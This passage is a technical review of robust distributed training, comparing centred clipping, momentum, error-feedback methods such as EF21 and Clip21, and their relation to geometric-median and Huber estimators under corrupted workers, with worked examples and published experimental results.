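The main experimental evidence for combining centred clipping with momentum comes from Karimireddy and colleagues' 2021 paper. They trained ResNet-20 for 100 passes over CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and a batch of 32 images per worker. The small batch made the test harder because it produces noisier gradients, which make attacks harder to filter out. They compared the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping, with the momentum parameter β set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99.

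The four attacks were "a little is enough", inner-product manipulation, bit-flipping (corrupted workers reversed the sign of their gradients) and label-flipping (they trained on wrong labels). According to the main text, 11 workers were corrupted for inner-product manipulation and five for each of the other attacks.

Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate for every rule, most of all against the two 2019 attacks. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and against those two attacks it performed almost as well as training with no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues ran each setting at least twice and published the results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

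The paper is inconsistent about how many workers were corrupted. Its appendix gives 11 for all the attacks, and a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations for the "a little is enough" attack. That attack's formula gives this shift for 11 corrupted workers, but only about 0.25 for five. The number matters for judging the result because withstanding 11 corrupted workers out of 25 is far harder than withstanding five.

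Özfatura and colleagues later repeated most of the setup with five corrupted workers and published the accuracies, averaged over five runs. The results for centred clipping here use τ = 1:

| Attack | Rule | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | Centred clipping | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| | Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |
| | Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
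| Inner-product manipulation | Centred clipping | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| | Geometric median | 58.6% | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| | Trimmed mean | 85.0% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| Label-flipping | Centred clipping | 85.3% | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| | Geometric median | 85.3% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| | Trimmed mean | 80.2% | 76.8% | 80.0% |

These figures support the main claim. Momentum more than doubles the accuracy of centred clipping against "a little is enough", and centred clipping with β = 0.99 is the best of the three rules against that attack. Much of the protection comes from momentum, since without it the trimmed mean beats centred clipping against both of the 2019 attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that centred clipping "can achieve good accuracy even without momentum", which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 36.9%.

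The radii in the two studies differ at some values of β. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β when the workers send the averaged form of momentum, so their usual radius of 100 becomes 10 at β = 0.9 and 1 at β = 0.99. The radius in the last column of the table is therefore the same as theirs, while the radius in the first column is one-hundredth of theirs.

Özfatura and colleagues also tested ten corrupted workers out of 25, again with τ = 1. Momentum of β = 0.99 raised centred clipping's accuracy from 13.0% to 83.1% against inner-product manipulation, but only from 19.3% to 56.7% against "a little is enough". The near-perfect result of 2021 against "a little is enough" agrees with the later results for five corrupted workers but not with those for ten. Whichever number is right, the original experiment is weak evidence that the method withstands "a little is enough" when close to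 half the workers are corrupted.

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight aggregation rules and six values of β, repeating each setting five times. On CIFAR-10 they used a different image classifier and 25 workers, five of them corrupted in the main results. Most of the robust rules came close to attack-free accuracy with β = 0.99. Centred clipping was less consistent. At β = 0.99 it resisted the "a little is enough" attack but did much worse against label-flipping than it had without momentum. It could perform well at other settings, such as β = 0.9.

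Özfatura and colleagues found no such loss under label-flipping at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, however, they found that accuracy fell from 83.7% without momentum to 79.5% at β = 0.99, so a clipping radius that is too small for the chosen β may explain some of the disagreement. They also designed an attack on the centre itself, which cut accuracy to 48.9% at τ = 1 and β = 0.99 with the same five corrupted workers.

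## What does error feedback do, and does it protect against corrupted workers?

Error feedback restores, in later rounds, what clipping or compression removes from workers' messages. Engineers developed it for training runs where every worker is trusted. On its own, it gives no lasting protection against corrupted workers, because it also restores the clipped part of hostile messages.

### How clipping stalls honest training

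Many systems clip each worker's gradient to protect privacy. Differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, requires limiting how far any one person's data can change the result and adding enough random noise to hide a change of that size. Clipping sets the limit, and in the simplest method each worker clips its gradient around zero and the server averages the clipped gradients.

With a single worker this does little harm, since a clipped gradient keeps its direction. With several workers, clipping can change the direction of the average or cancel it altogether. Khirirat, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023), in *Clip21*, give an example with one parameter θ and two honest workers, whose losses are

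L_1 = bθ²/2 and L_2 = −aθ²/2, with b > a > 0.

The average loss is (b − a)θ²/4, which has its minimum at θ = 0. The two gradients are bθ and −aθ. If θ is at least τ/a, both have length at least τ, so clipping turns them into τ and −τ, and their average is zero.

With b = 3, a = 1 and τ = 1, the gradients at θ = 5 are 15 and −5, which average 5. The server receives the clipped values 1 and −1, which cancel, so the model never moves. The same happens from any starting point of 1 or more. Raising b can make the true gradient where the model is stuck arbitrarily large without changing what the server receives.

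The second worker's loss has no minimum, but clipping can also stall training with ordinary losses. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example by Chen, Wu and Hong in which the losses are (θ − 3)²/2 and (θ + 3)²/2. The best θ is again zero, but with τ = 1, a model that starts anywhere between −2 and 2 stays where it is.

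Compression causes a similar problem. Gradients of large models are slow to send, so workers often send compressed versions. Top-k compression, for example, keeps the k largest entries and replaces the rest with zeros. *EF21* (Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin, 2021) explains why a model trained this way may be unable to settle at the minimum. The workers' gradients cancel there, but each is generally nonzero. Compression distorts each gradient differently, so they no longer cancel and the model moves away. In one example with three parameters, keeping only the largest entry makes the model diverge exponentially.

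### Carrying the error forward

In *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014) reduced every gradient entry to a single bit when they trained speech-recognition networks. They lost little or no accuracy as long as they carried the rounding error from each batch to the next, a technique they called error feedback. They trained a network of 46 million parameters up to 6.3 times as fast with eight GPUs as with one.

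In this original version, each worker keeps a vector e_i of everything it has not yet sent. In every round, it adds the new gradient g_i, scaled by the learning rate η, to e_i to get p = e_i + ηg_i. It sends the compressed vector C(p) and keeps the remainder by setting e_i ← p − C(p).

Suppose that a worker's gradient is (3, 2) in every round, that it may send only the larger entry, and that η is 1:

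| Round | Gradient plus backlog | Sent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (6, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |

Without error feedback, the worker would send (3, 0) every time and the second parameter would never change. With it, the four messages add up to (9, 8), which is the sum of the four gradients, (12, 8), minus the (3, 0) still in the backlog.

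Error feedback was used in practice before its theory was well developed. *Accelerated Distributed Optimization with Compression and Error Feedback* (Gao, Rodomanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first proofs came in 2018 and covered only a single worker. Extensions to several workers assumed that gradients were bounded or similar across workers, and Richtárik and colleagues point out that even simple quadratic losses violate both assumptions. Meanwhile, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had adopted variants of error feedback, and developers had trained large transformer models with them.

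The 2014 version of error feedback does not suit clipping. If the gradient stays at 3 and τ is 1, each round adds 3 to the worker's backlog of unsent gradient, but clipping lets the worker send only 1, so the backlog grows by 2 every round.

### Correcting a running estimate

Richtárik and colleagues changed what the worker remembers. In their method, EF21, worker i keeps a running estimate v_i of its own gradient, and compresses only the gap between the two:

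v_i ← v_i + C(g_i − v_i)

Each worker sends the correction C(g_i − v_i). The server keeps the average of all the estimates, adds the average correction to it in each round, and updates the model with the result.

The method works because the gap can shrink to zero, whereas the gradient usually cannot. As training settles, each worker's gradient approaches a fixed vector. Compressing that vector directly would cause the same error every round, but the error from compressing the gap shrinks to zero as the gap does. In the (3, 2) example, the estimate is (3, 0) after one round and (3, 2) after two, and the corrections are zero from then on.

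The proof requires a contractive compressor, meaning one that satisfies

E‖C(z) − z‖² ≤ (1 − q)‖z‖²

for every vector z, with a fixed q above 0 and at most 1. For Top-k on vectors with d entries, q is k/d, since the k largest entries always hold at least that share of the squared length. If the losses are also smooth, so that a small change in the model changes the gradients only a little, the expected squared length of the true gradient falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. The best earlier guarantee was 1/T^(2/3), and it needed bounded gradients. EF21 needs no limit on how much the workers' data differ.

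In experiments by Richtárik and colleagues, the 2014 method got stuck at a limited accuracy, while EF21 kept improving and tolerated larger learning rates. This is not a neutral comparison, because the same researchers designed EF21. *Tight analyses of first-order methods with error feedback* (Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2025) compares the two methods on equal terms by deriving the best possible convergence rate for each in a simplified setting. *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the exact analysis to any number of workers.

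### Clip21

Khirirat and colleagues replaced C with the clipping operator. The resulting method, Clip21, needed a new proof because clipping has no fixed q. Clipping to length 1 removes 99% of a vector of length 100 and 99.9% of a vector of length 1,000.

If the worker's gradient stays fixed, each round moves v_i straight towards it by τ, until the remaining distance is τ or less and the next round covers all of it. If v_i starts at distance D from the gradient, it therefore matches the gradient exactly after D/τ rounds, rounded up.

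In real training the gradient changes as the model does, but Khirirat and colleagues prove that the estimates still catch up with it if the learning rate is small enough. When v_i starts at zero and the worker's first gradient has length G, clipping stops affecting that worker after at most 2(G − τ)/τ + 1 rounds. With G = 10 and τ = 0.5, that is 39 rounds. From then on v_i equals the current gradient, and the method is ordinary gradient descent.

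Clip21 also escapes from the sticking point in the two-worker example. Both estimates start at zero. They are 1 and −1 after the first round and 5 and −5 after the fifth, so they cancel for five rounds. In the sixth round v_1 rises to 6, while v_2 stays at −5, its target. The average is now 0.5, and the model starts to move towards the minimum.

The expected squared length of the true gradient falls like 1/K over K rounds, the same rate as without clipping. Earlier guarantees for clipped training with several workers gave 1/√K and required bounded gradients and similar data. But the learning rate that the new proof allows shrinks with τ² when the clipping radius τ is small, so a very small radius can still make training very slow.

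Khirirat and colleagues tested Clip21 on logistic regression with ten workers, sorting the data by label so that the workers' gradients would differ. At a clipping radius of τ = 0.01, Clip21's solution after 10,000 rounds was about six times as accurate as plain clipping's on two of the datasets. Error feedback had less to correct when the radius was larger. In a separate regression test, the two methods did equally well at τ = 1, but plain clipping did not converge at τ = 0.1.

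### Why noise breaks it and momentum repairs it

These guarantees assume full gradients, meaning each worker uses all its data in every round. With random batches, clipping can introduce a new bias that error feedback doesn't remove.

Suppose v_i already equals the worker's true gradient, so the gap consists only of batch noise. Let the noise be 4 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, which averages to zero. With τ = 1, clipping shortens the 4 to 1 and leaves the −1 unchanged, so the clipped noise averages −0.6 and the estimate is too low by 0.6 on average. Training then settles where the true gradient is 0.6 instead of zero. Adding workers with the same kind of noise does not help, because they all have the same bias.

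Islamov and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can occur on a simple convex problem. They analysed an idealised version of Clip21 that uses the true gradient as the centre, which no real worker could do, and showed that even this version never gets close to the minimum. In their simulations, the real method started near the minimum and drifted away, and adding workers did not help.

Larger batches help, but they have to be very large. On the problem in the proof, reaching a gradient of length ε takes at least 0.45σ²/ε² examples per worker in every round, unless the clipping radius is very small. If ε is one-hundredth of σ, that is 4,500 examples.

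Fatkhullin, Tyurin and Richtárik (2023), in *Momentum Provably Improves Error Feedback!*, had already found the same defect in EF21, and they repaired it with worker momentum. The worker compresses the gap between its momentum m_i and its estimate:

v_i ← v_i + C(m_i − v_i)

Centred clipping uses the same momentum to make hostile shifts stand out from the noise, while Clip21 uses it to keep the noise small enough that it is not clipped. In the example, momentum with β = 0.99 reduces the noise's standard deviation from 2 to about 0.14. The noise then very rarely exceeds the clipping radius of 1, so clipping introduces hardly any bias.

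Fatkhullin and colleagues proved that EF21 with momentum converges with batches as small as a single example. They also proved that, for high accuracy, the number of rounds needed falls in proportion to the number of workers. Earlier guarantees for EF21 with random batches did not show this speedup. Islamov and colleagues proved a similar result for clipping, provided that extreme noise values are rare enough. The squared length of the gradient falls like 1/√(nT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of workers and T is the number of rounds.

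The method Clip21-SGD2M uses a second momentum on the server when workers add privacy noise. The server keeps adding corrections to a running total, so without the second momentum, the privacy noise from every round would build up in that total.

The failure without momentum was mild when they trained two real networks, the image classifiers ResNet-20 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with random batches. Plain clipping steadily lost accuracy as the radius shrank, whereas Clip21 was much more stable even without momentum. Adding momentum improved Clip21 further at small radii. In the tests with privacy noise, which used images of handwritten digits, error feedback with momentum was only slightly better than plain clipping on one network and no better on the other.

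### One shared centre or one per worker

Written with x_i for worker i's message, the two updates are:

- **Centred clipping:** v ← v + (1/n) Σ clip_τ(x_i − v)
- **Clip21:** v_i ← v_i + clip_τ(x_i − v_i), with the average (1/n) Σ v_i as the result

If all the centres start at the same point, both methods give the same result in the first round. Before the second round, centred clipping moves every worker's centre to the new average, whereas Clip21 leaves each centre where its worker's own correction put it.

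| | Centred clipping | Clip21 |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | One, shared by all workers | One per worker |
| What a centre follows | The bulk of the messages | One worker's own gradient |
| Who clips | Normally the server | The worker |
| Effect on a distant message | Limits its pull in every round | Admits it in full, a piece at a time |
| Result if messages stay fixed | A point where the clipped deviations cancel | The plain average |
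| Workers assumed honest | A sufficient majority | All |

The shared centre does not fix the stalling problem. In the two-worker example at θ = 5, the messages are 15 and −5. With the centre at zero and τ = 1, the clipped deviations are 1 and −1, which cancel, so the centre and the update both stay at zero. Any other centre between −4 and 14 would not move either. The convergence proof by Karimireddy and colleagues avoids this case by assuming that all honest workers have the same true gradient.

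Using a separate centre for each worker fixes the stall by trusting every worker's messages. If one worker's messages persistently differ from the rest, Clip21 includes the difference in full, as information about that worker's data. Centred clipping reduces the influence of the difference, whether it comes from unusual data or from an attack.

Khirirat and colleagues do not claim that their method protects against corrupted workers. They write that they do not consider the Byzantine setting and that the method is for workers whose outputs can be trusted. In an appendix on its similarity to centred clipping, they note that centred clipping uses one shared centre, while their method uses n separate ones. They also describe the shared centre as a way to learn which workers are honest. This is an overstatement, because centred clipping only limits each message's influence and never identifies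 honest workers.

### What a corrupted worker can do to Clip21

The earlier five-worker example shows how much the choice of centre matters. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 in every round, and a corrupted worker sends 100. All centres start at 0.8, and τ is 0.5. For now, we assume that every worker's correction is properly clipped.

After one round of Clip21, the honest workers' centres have reached their messages exactly, and their corrections are zero from then on. The corrupted worker's centre has only moved from 0.8 to 1.3, but it goes on rising by 0.5 per round. After k rounds the average of the five centres is

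(4.0 + 0.8 + 0.5k)/5 = 0.96 + 0.1k

until the corrupted centre reaches 100. It is 99.2 away at the start, so this takes 199 rounds.

| Round | Centred clipping | Clip21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.112 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.125 | 1.96 |
| 40 | 1.125 | 4.96 |
| 199 | 1.125 | 20.8 |

The final value of 20.8 is the mean of the five messages, which the server would have got in the first round without clipping.

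Centred clipping stops at 1.125 because the honest workers' deviations cancel the corrupted worker's 0.5 at that point. Their deviations turn negative as the shared centre rises above 1.0, and at 1.125 they add up to −0.5. This cancellation doesn't happen in Clip21, because each honest worker compares its message only with its own centre. The two are equal, so the worker sends a correction of zero, however far the average has moved.

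A smaller radius only delays the result. At τ = 0.05, the corrupted centre takes 1,984 rounds to reach 100, while the slowest honest centre reaches its own worker's value in six. That delay might be enough to contain one very large message in a short run, but an attacker can do damage with a much smaller one. If the corrupted worker sends −10 and τ is 0.5, the average falls below zero after ten rounds and settles at −1.2 after 22. The honest mean is 1.0, so the model moves in the wrong direction once the average is negative.

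A corrupted worker can also send a correction of length τ in the same direction in every round of training, without aiming at a fixed value. With a corrupted share δ, the average can then drift by δτ per round, or by 100 over 1,000 rounds in this example. The long-run breakdown point is therefore 1/n, no better than that of the plain mean.

These calculations hold the honest messages fixed. In real training, the honest gradients change as the model moves and counteract the attack, so a constant hostile message would move the model only to the point where the plain average of all the messages is zero. An attacker who keeps increasing the message can move the model further.

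The slow drift also depends on the server enforcing the clipping. In Clip21, the workers clip their own corrections and the server adds up what it receives. A corrupted worker can skip the clipping and send 99.2 in the first round, which takes the average to 20.8, or it can send something much larger. The server can prevent this by clipping every correction again on arrival, which leaves honest corrections unchanged because they are already short enough. Under secure aggregation, this requires the same resource-intensive checks on hidden data as centred clipping does.

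Error feedback can also make an accidental fault last longer. If a hardware error adds a vector z to one correction on its way to the server, the server's running average is wrong by z/n in that round and every later one. The worker's own copy of v_i does not contain the error, so its later corrections do not remove it. With plain averaging, the same fault would corrupt only one round's aggregate. If the fault instead occurs while the worker is computing the gradient, both copies of v_i contain it and later corrections remove it.

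A server that keeps a separate centre for each worker therefore needs another defence. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026), the server stores a separate estimate for each worker and combines these estimates with a robust aggregation rule instead of an average.

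## Do these methods estimate a geometric median?

Centred clipping converges to a point between the mean and the geometric median of the workers' messages. This point is near the median when the clipping radius is small and near the mean when it is large. Clip21 does not estimate a median across workers.

In 2024 Schaipp and colleagues made the stronger claim that both methods are "secretly estimating the geometric median of the gradients returned across all nodes". If this were literally true, the methods would share a strength and a weakness of the geometric median. It withstands the corruption of almost half of the workers, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that it can miss the optimum even when every worker is honest.

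### The derivation for one stream of gradients

Suppose gradients arrive one at a time, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and we want to find the distribution's geometric median without storing the gradients. This median is the point v that minimises the expected distance E‖v − g‖ to a random gradient g.

One approach is to keep an estimate v and, after each gradient g, take a small step to reduce the distance ‖v − g‖. The distance falls at the same rate however close v is to g, so an ordinary gradient step always has length τ and can overshoot. With v = 0.9, g = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the step moves v to 1.4.

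Schaipp and colleagues use the stochastic proximal point method instead. The new estimate is the point y that minimises

‖y − g‖ + ‖y − v‖²/(2τ).

The first term is smaller for points nearer the new gradient. The second penalises distance from the old estimate, and a larger τ weakens this penalty. Minimising a function plus a penalty of this kind is called applying the function's proximal operator.

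The minimum can be found in four steps:

1. The best y lies on the line segment between v and g. For any point off the segment, the nearest point on it is closer to both ends.
2. Let D be the distance from v to g, and let s be the distance from v to y. The quantity to minimise is then (D − s) + s²/(2τ).
3. Its derivative with respect to s is −1 + s/τ, which is zero at s = τ.
4. If D is less than τ, the quantity is still falling when y reaches g, so the best choice is s = D.

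The estimate therefore moves towards g by τ or by the whole distance, whichever is shorter:

v ← v + clip_τ(g − v)

This is exactly the clipped update, and the clipping radius is the step size of the proximal method.

Replacing the distance with half its square gives a different update. The quantity to minimise becomes (D − s)²/2 + s²/(2τ), which is smallest at s = τD/(1 + τ). The update is then

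v ← βv + (1 − β)g, with β = 1/(1 + τ),

which is momentum. The usual β = 0.9 corresponds to τ = 1/9. The mean is the point with the smallest expected squared distance, so momentum tracks the mean of the gradients while clipping tracks their geometric median. A third choice, the sum of the absolute differences in each entry, leads to the coordinate-wise median:

| What the method minimises on average | Update | What it tracks |
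|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | Move a fixed fraction of the way to g | Mean |
| Distance | Move towards g by at most τ | Geometric median |
| Sum of absolute differences | Move each entry towards g by at most τ | Coordinate-wise median |

The difference between momentum and clipping is clearest with an outlier. If the estimate is 1.0 and a gradient of 100 arrives, momentum with β = 0.9 moves the estimate to 10.9, while clipping with τ = 0.5 moves it to 1.5. If the next gradient is 1.0, the momentum estimate only falls to 9.91, while the clipped estimate returns to 1.0.

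Clipping can also be written as momentum with a variable weight. A gradient within τ of the estimate gets a weight of 1 and replaces the estimate. A gradient 10τ away gets a weight of 0.1, and one 100τ away gets 0.01.

The derivation requires carrying the estimate v from one gradient to the next, so the median interpretation does not apply to clipping in general. If v is reset to zero before each gradient, the update becomes clip_τ(g), which is ordinary gradient clipping, and the result of that single step can be far from any median. Applying momentum to gradients already clipped around zero does not give a median either, because it tracks the mean of the clipped gradients, as Schaipp and colleagues point out.

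Even then, a fixed radius gives only an approximation. Schaipp and colleagues bound how much the expected distance at the average of the estimates exceeds the smallest possible value. After T gradients, the excess is at most of order

D_0²/(τT) + τ,

where D_0 is the initial distance from the median. More gradients shrink only the first term. For the estimate to converge to the median, τ has to shrink as well, for example in proportion to 1/√T. The bound also assumes that the distribution of gradients stays fixed, whereas in training it changes whenever the model does. The estimate then follows a moving target.

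Schaipp and colleagues presented the link to centred clipping and Clip21 as apparently new in their first version, dated 20 February 2024. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues, 2025), clipping gives running estimates of the median of gradients across iterations, and the derivation supports this. Neither this abstract nor the original one names centred clipping or Clip21, so the new title is not evidence that they withdrew the claim.

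### With several workers, the target is a Huber estimator

Unlike the single-stream method, centred clipping handles n messages together. Each step averages n proximal steps, which differs from taking one proximal step on the average distance. Finding a loss whose gradient is the clipped deviation helps show where these steps lead.

The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, has this property. For a vector z,

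h_τ(z) = ‖z‖²/2 if ‖z‖ is at most τ, and τ‖z‖ − τ²/2 otherwise.

Both formulas equal τ²/2 at ‖z‖ = τ. The gradient is z in the quadratic part and τz/‖z‖ in the linear part, so it is clip_τ(z) in both.

Now let H(v) be the average of h_τ(v − x_i) over the n messages. Its gradient is −(1/n) Σ clip_τ(x_i − v), and one step of centred clipping is

v ← v − ∇H(v),

which is ordinary gradient descent on H with a step size of 1. That step size is safe because moving v by some distance changes the gradient of H by at most the same distance. If the messages stay fixed, repeated steps never increase H, and v converges to a minimum. The minimum is the Huber estimator of the messages. Gaucher and colleagues also identify centred clipping as a Huber estimator for vectors, and their error bound for it vanishes when no worker is corrupted, unlike their bound for the geometric median.

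Schaipp and colleagues also consider the Huber loss, but they take a proximal step on it, which gives a different update. That update has a second parameter and never moves the estimate all the way to the new gradient.

The three estimators differ in how strongly a message pulls on the estimate. For the mean, the pull is proportional to the message's distance from the estimate. For the geometric median, every message pulls equally hard regardless of distance. For the Huber estimator, the pull grows with distance up to τ and then stays constant. If τ is smaller than the distance from v to every message, all n deviations are clipped to the same length. The result then settles where the clipped deviations sum to zero, which is the condition for a geometric median that does not coincide with a message.

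In the five-worker example, with messages of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, centred clipping converged to 1.125 when τ was 0.5. With τ = 0.05, the messages 0.9 and 1.1 are outside the radius and their clipped deviations cancel. The two messages at 1.0 then have to offset the corrupted worker's clipped deviation of 0.05, so 2 − 2v + 0.05 = 0 and the limit v is 1.025. As τ shrinks further, the limit approaches the median, 1.0. For radii between about 0.13 and 79.2, the limit is 1 + τ/4. For larger radii, no message is clipped and the limit is the mean, 20.8.

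So the claim is approximately right for small radii. The function h_τ(z)/τ always lies between ‖z‖ − τ/2 and the distance ‖z‖, so the Huber estimator's average distance from the messages is at most τ/2 more than the geometric median's. At τ = 0.5 in the example, the average distances are 19.875 and 19.84, a difference of 0.035. The bound is not useful when τ is much larger than the spread of the messages.

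Published experiments used both kinds of radius. In the 16-machine test by Gorbunov and colleagues, the rule was close to a mean at a radius of 10 and considerably closer to a median at a radius of 1. At Karimireddy and colleagues' usual radius of 100 for unaveraged messages, the rule acts nearly like a mean on honest workers' messages.

### Clip21 tracks each worker over time

For a single worker, Clip21 matches the derivation more closely than centred clipping does. Worker i's update, v_i ← v_i + clip_τ(g_i − v_i), is exactly the proximal step for its own stream of gradients. When the gradients are noisy and the radius is small, v_i tracks the median of worker i's recent gradients.

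But the server then takes a plain average of the n estimates, so the result is an average of each worker's median over time, not a median across workers. If a corrupted worker sends 100 in every round, the median of its messages is 100, which is why its centre drifted to 100 in the earlier example.

A median over time does help with a different problem, a worker that is only occasionally wrong. Suppose a worker's gradient is 1.0 except in one round in ten, when a fault makes it 100. The average of its gradients is 10.9, but the median is 1.0. With τ = 0.5, the worker's centre rises to 1.5 in the faulty round and returns to 1.0 in the next, as long as the fault occurs before the clipping.

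The median interpretation also explains why random batches cause errors in Clip21. The noise in the earlier example has a mean of zero but a median of −1, and clipping pulls the estimate towards the median.

### When a median misses the optimum

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that there are simple convex problems on which ordinary distributed SGD reaches the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not. The result holds for any number of workers, when all of them are honest and the noise has bounded variance. This seems at first to conflict with Schaipp and colleagues, who recommend medians for noisy gradients and classify centred clipping as a median method.

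One of their examples is a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Most draws are close to 1, but a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5 and the median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26.

This becomes a training problem if the loss for a draw x is (θ − x)²/2. The gradient is then θ − x, and the average loss is smallest at θ = 1.5. If each of many honest workers sends the gradient for one draw and the server takes the median, the update is zero near θ = 1.26. Training stops there, although the true gradient is still about −0.24. Adding workers doesn't remove this error, because it only makes the median more precise.

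Centred clipping has the same weakness if the radius is small. The next table gives the point where it settles on this distribution with an unlimited number of honest workers, alongside its limit for the five messages that include one corrupted value:

| Clipping radius τ | Skewed data, all honest | Five messages, one corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.260 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.265 | 1.033 |
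| 1 | 1.414 | 1.250 |
| 10 | 1.496 | 3.500 |
| 100 | 1.500 | 20.800 |
| **Honest mean** | **1.500** | **1.000** |

A larger clipping radius brings the result closer to the honest mean when the data are skewed, but further from it when a worker is corrupted. Centred clipping avoids the 2021 result only to the extent that it differs from a geometric median. In Karimireddy and colleagues' robustness proof, the radius is infinite when no workers are corrupted, so the bias disappears.

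Schaipp and colleagues' own theory allows for the bias too. They analyse SGD in which each step uses the median of several fresh gradients. The smallest expected squared length of the true gradient over T rounds is at most of order

1/(ηT) + η + b² + ε²,

where η is the learning rate, b measures how far the median is from the true gradient on average, and ε is the error in computing the median. More rounds and a smaller learning rate do not reduce b². In the skewed example, b is about 0.24, and training does indeed stop where the gradient has that length.

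They assume symmetric noise, which has no such bias, for their main positive result. The coordinate-wise median of an odd number of gradients (at least three) then converges at a rate of 1/√T, even if the noise has infinite variance and grows with the gradient. The plain average can fail in that setting. Karimireddy and colleagues' example has finite variance but is skewed. A median is therefore a good choice when extreme values are equally likely on both sides, but a poor one when they are mostly on one side and carry real information.

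Noise can also make a median imprecise without biasing it. In another of Karimireddy and colleagues' examples, each honest worker sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. If 13 of 25 workers send +1, the mean is 0.04 but the median is 1, and changing one +1 to −1 would switch the median to −1. The errors cancel over many rounds, but the server loses the benefit of averaging 25 messages. Centred clipping with radius τ = 0.5 settles at 0.54 on the same messages, and any radius above 1.04 gives the mean.

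### The imbalanced MNIST test

Karimireddy and colleagues showed the problem on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They made each digit class half as common as the one before, so the first class had about half of the images. They shuffled the images and divided them equally among 16 workers, none of which were corrupted. Each worker computed its gradient on one image at a time.

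The rules based on a median stopped at about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common classes. Gradients for images of the same digit are close together, and in most rounds the majority of the gradients come from those two classes. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum stay close to that majority and treat the gradients from the other eight digits as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to this accuracy.

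This directly tests the claim about centred clipping, because a rule that computed the geometric median would also have stopped at 75%. But the result depends on the radius. With the usual radius of 100, centred clipping probably shortened few or none of these gradients and so behaved much like a plain average. A radius well below the distance between the gradients of different digits would have made it behave more like the rules that failed.

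The test is also deliberately extreme. Each batch has one image, so each gradient comes from a single class. A batch of 32 images would usually mix several classes, so the workers' gradients would be more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues say that medians and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to a normal distribution. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks.

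### The 2024 experiments

Schaipp and colleagues tested medians and clipping on heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. None of their experiments had corrupted workers. *Robust Gradient Estimation in the Presence of Heavy-Tailed Noise*, which uses the same proximal method, lists distributed learning with corrupted nodes as one setting where gradients are heavy-tailed. But heavy-tailed noise is an imperfect substitute for an attack, because a corrupted worker can push the estimate the same way every round, whereas the effects of symmetric outliers tend to cancel. If the fifth worker in the running example sent 100 and −100 in turn, the limits for the two messages would be 1.125 and 0.875, which average to the honest mean.

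The synthetic tests used α-stable distributions. This family includes the normal distribution at α = 2, and its tails become heavier as α falls. The variance is infinite when α is below 2, and there is no finite mean when α is 1 or less, but the symmetric versions always have a median at their centre.

The simplest test was to estimate a fixed vector of ten numbers from 1,000 noisy samples, with τ = 0.01 and 50 repetitions. Clipping remained accurate as the noise became heavier-tailed, but momentum did not. This confirms the derivation in the setting it was made for, which has one stream, a fixed target and symmetric noise.

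Next they trained on the loss ‖θ‖²/2 with noise of α = 1.1. In the three versions of this experiment, the noise was independent across the entries of the gradient, grew with the length of θ, or was dependent across entries. Some methods combined five gradients per step, and the others used one.

- **Five gradients per step.** The coordinate-wise and geometric medians reached the lowest losses of all the methods. The plain average did not converge, and when the noise grew with θ it diverged immediately.
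- **One gradient per step.** Clipping each entry around a running estimate did best when the entries' noise was independent, and clipping the whole vector did best when it was dependent. Both reached much lower losses than clipping the gradient around zero.

The test with five gradients most closely resembles a server with five honest workers, and it supports using a median there. The advantage over clipping around zero agrees with the earlier argument for a good centre, but the running estimates used a clipping threshold of 1, while clipping around zero used a much larger threshold of 50, chosen as a compromise between slow progress and instability.

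In the language experiments, Schaipp and colleagues trained three small transformers. Two learned to predict text from the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 collections, and the third, the existing model DistilBERT, learned to answer questions from the SQuAD dataset. They tuned the learning rate for each method but fixed the clipping radius at 0.1 and the momentum at 0.9. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

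Clipping the whole vector around a running estimate gave a lower training loss than momentum on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and about the same loss on SQuAD. Clipping each entry separately always did worse. On WikiText-2, ordinary clipping around zero did better than clipping around the estimate. Tracking a median may therefore help a little when gradients are noisy, but no clipping method matched Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, on any of the three tasks.

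They also froze two of the language models at their starting weights and measured how well each method estimated the gradient over the whole dataset. On Penn Treebank, both forms of clipping reduced the error much faster at first, especially with the largest batches (1,024 examples), but momentum eventually had the lowest error. The full gradient is a mean, so a method that tracks a median should retain some error if the gradient noise is skewed. The fixed clipping radius could also explain some of clipping's remaining error.

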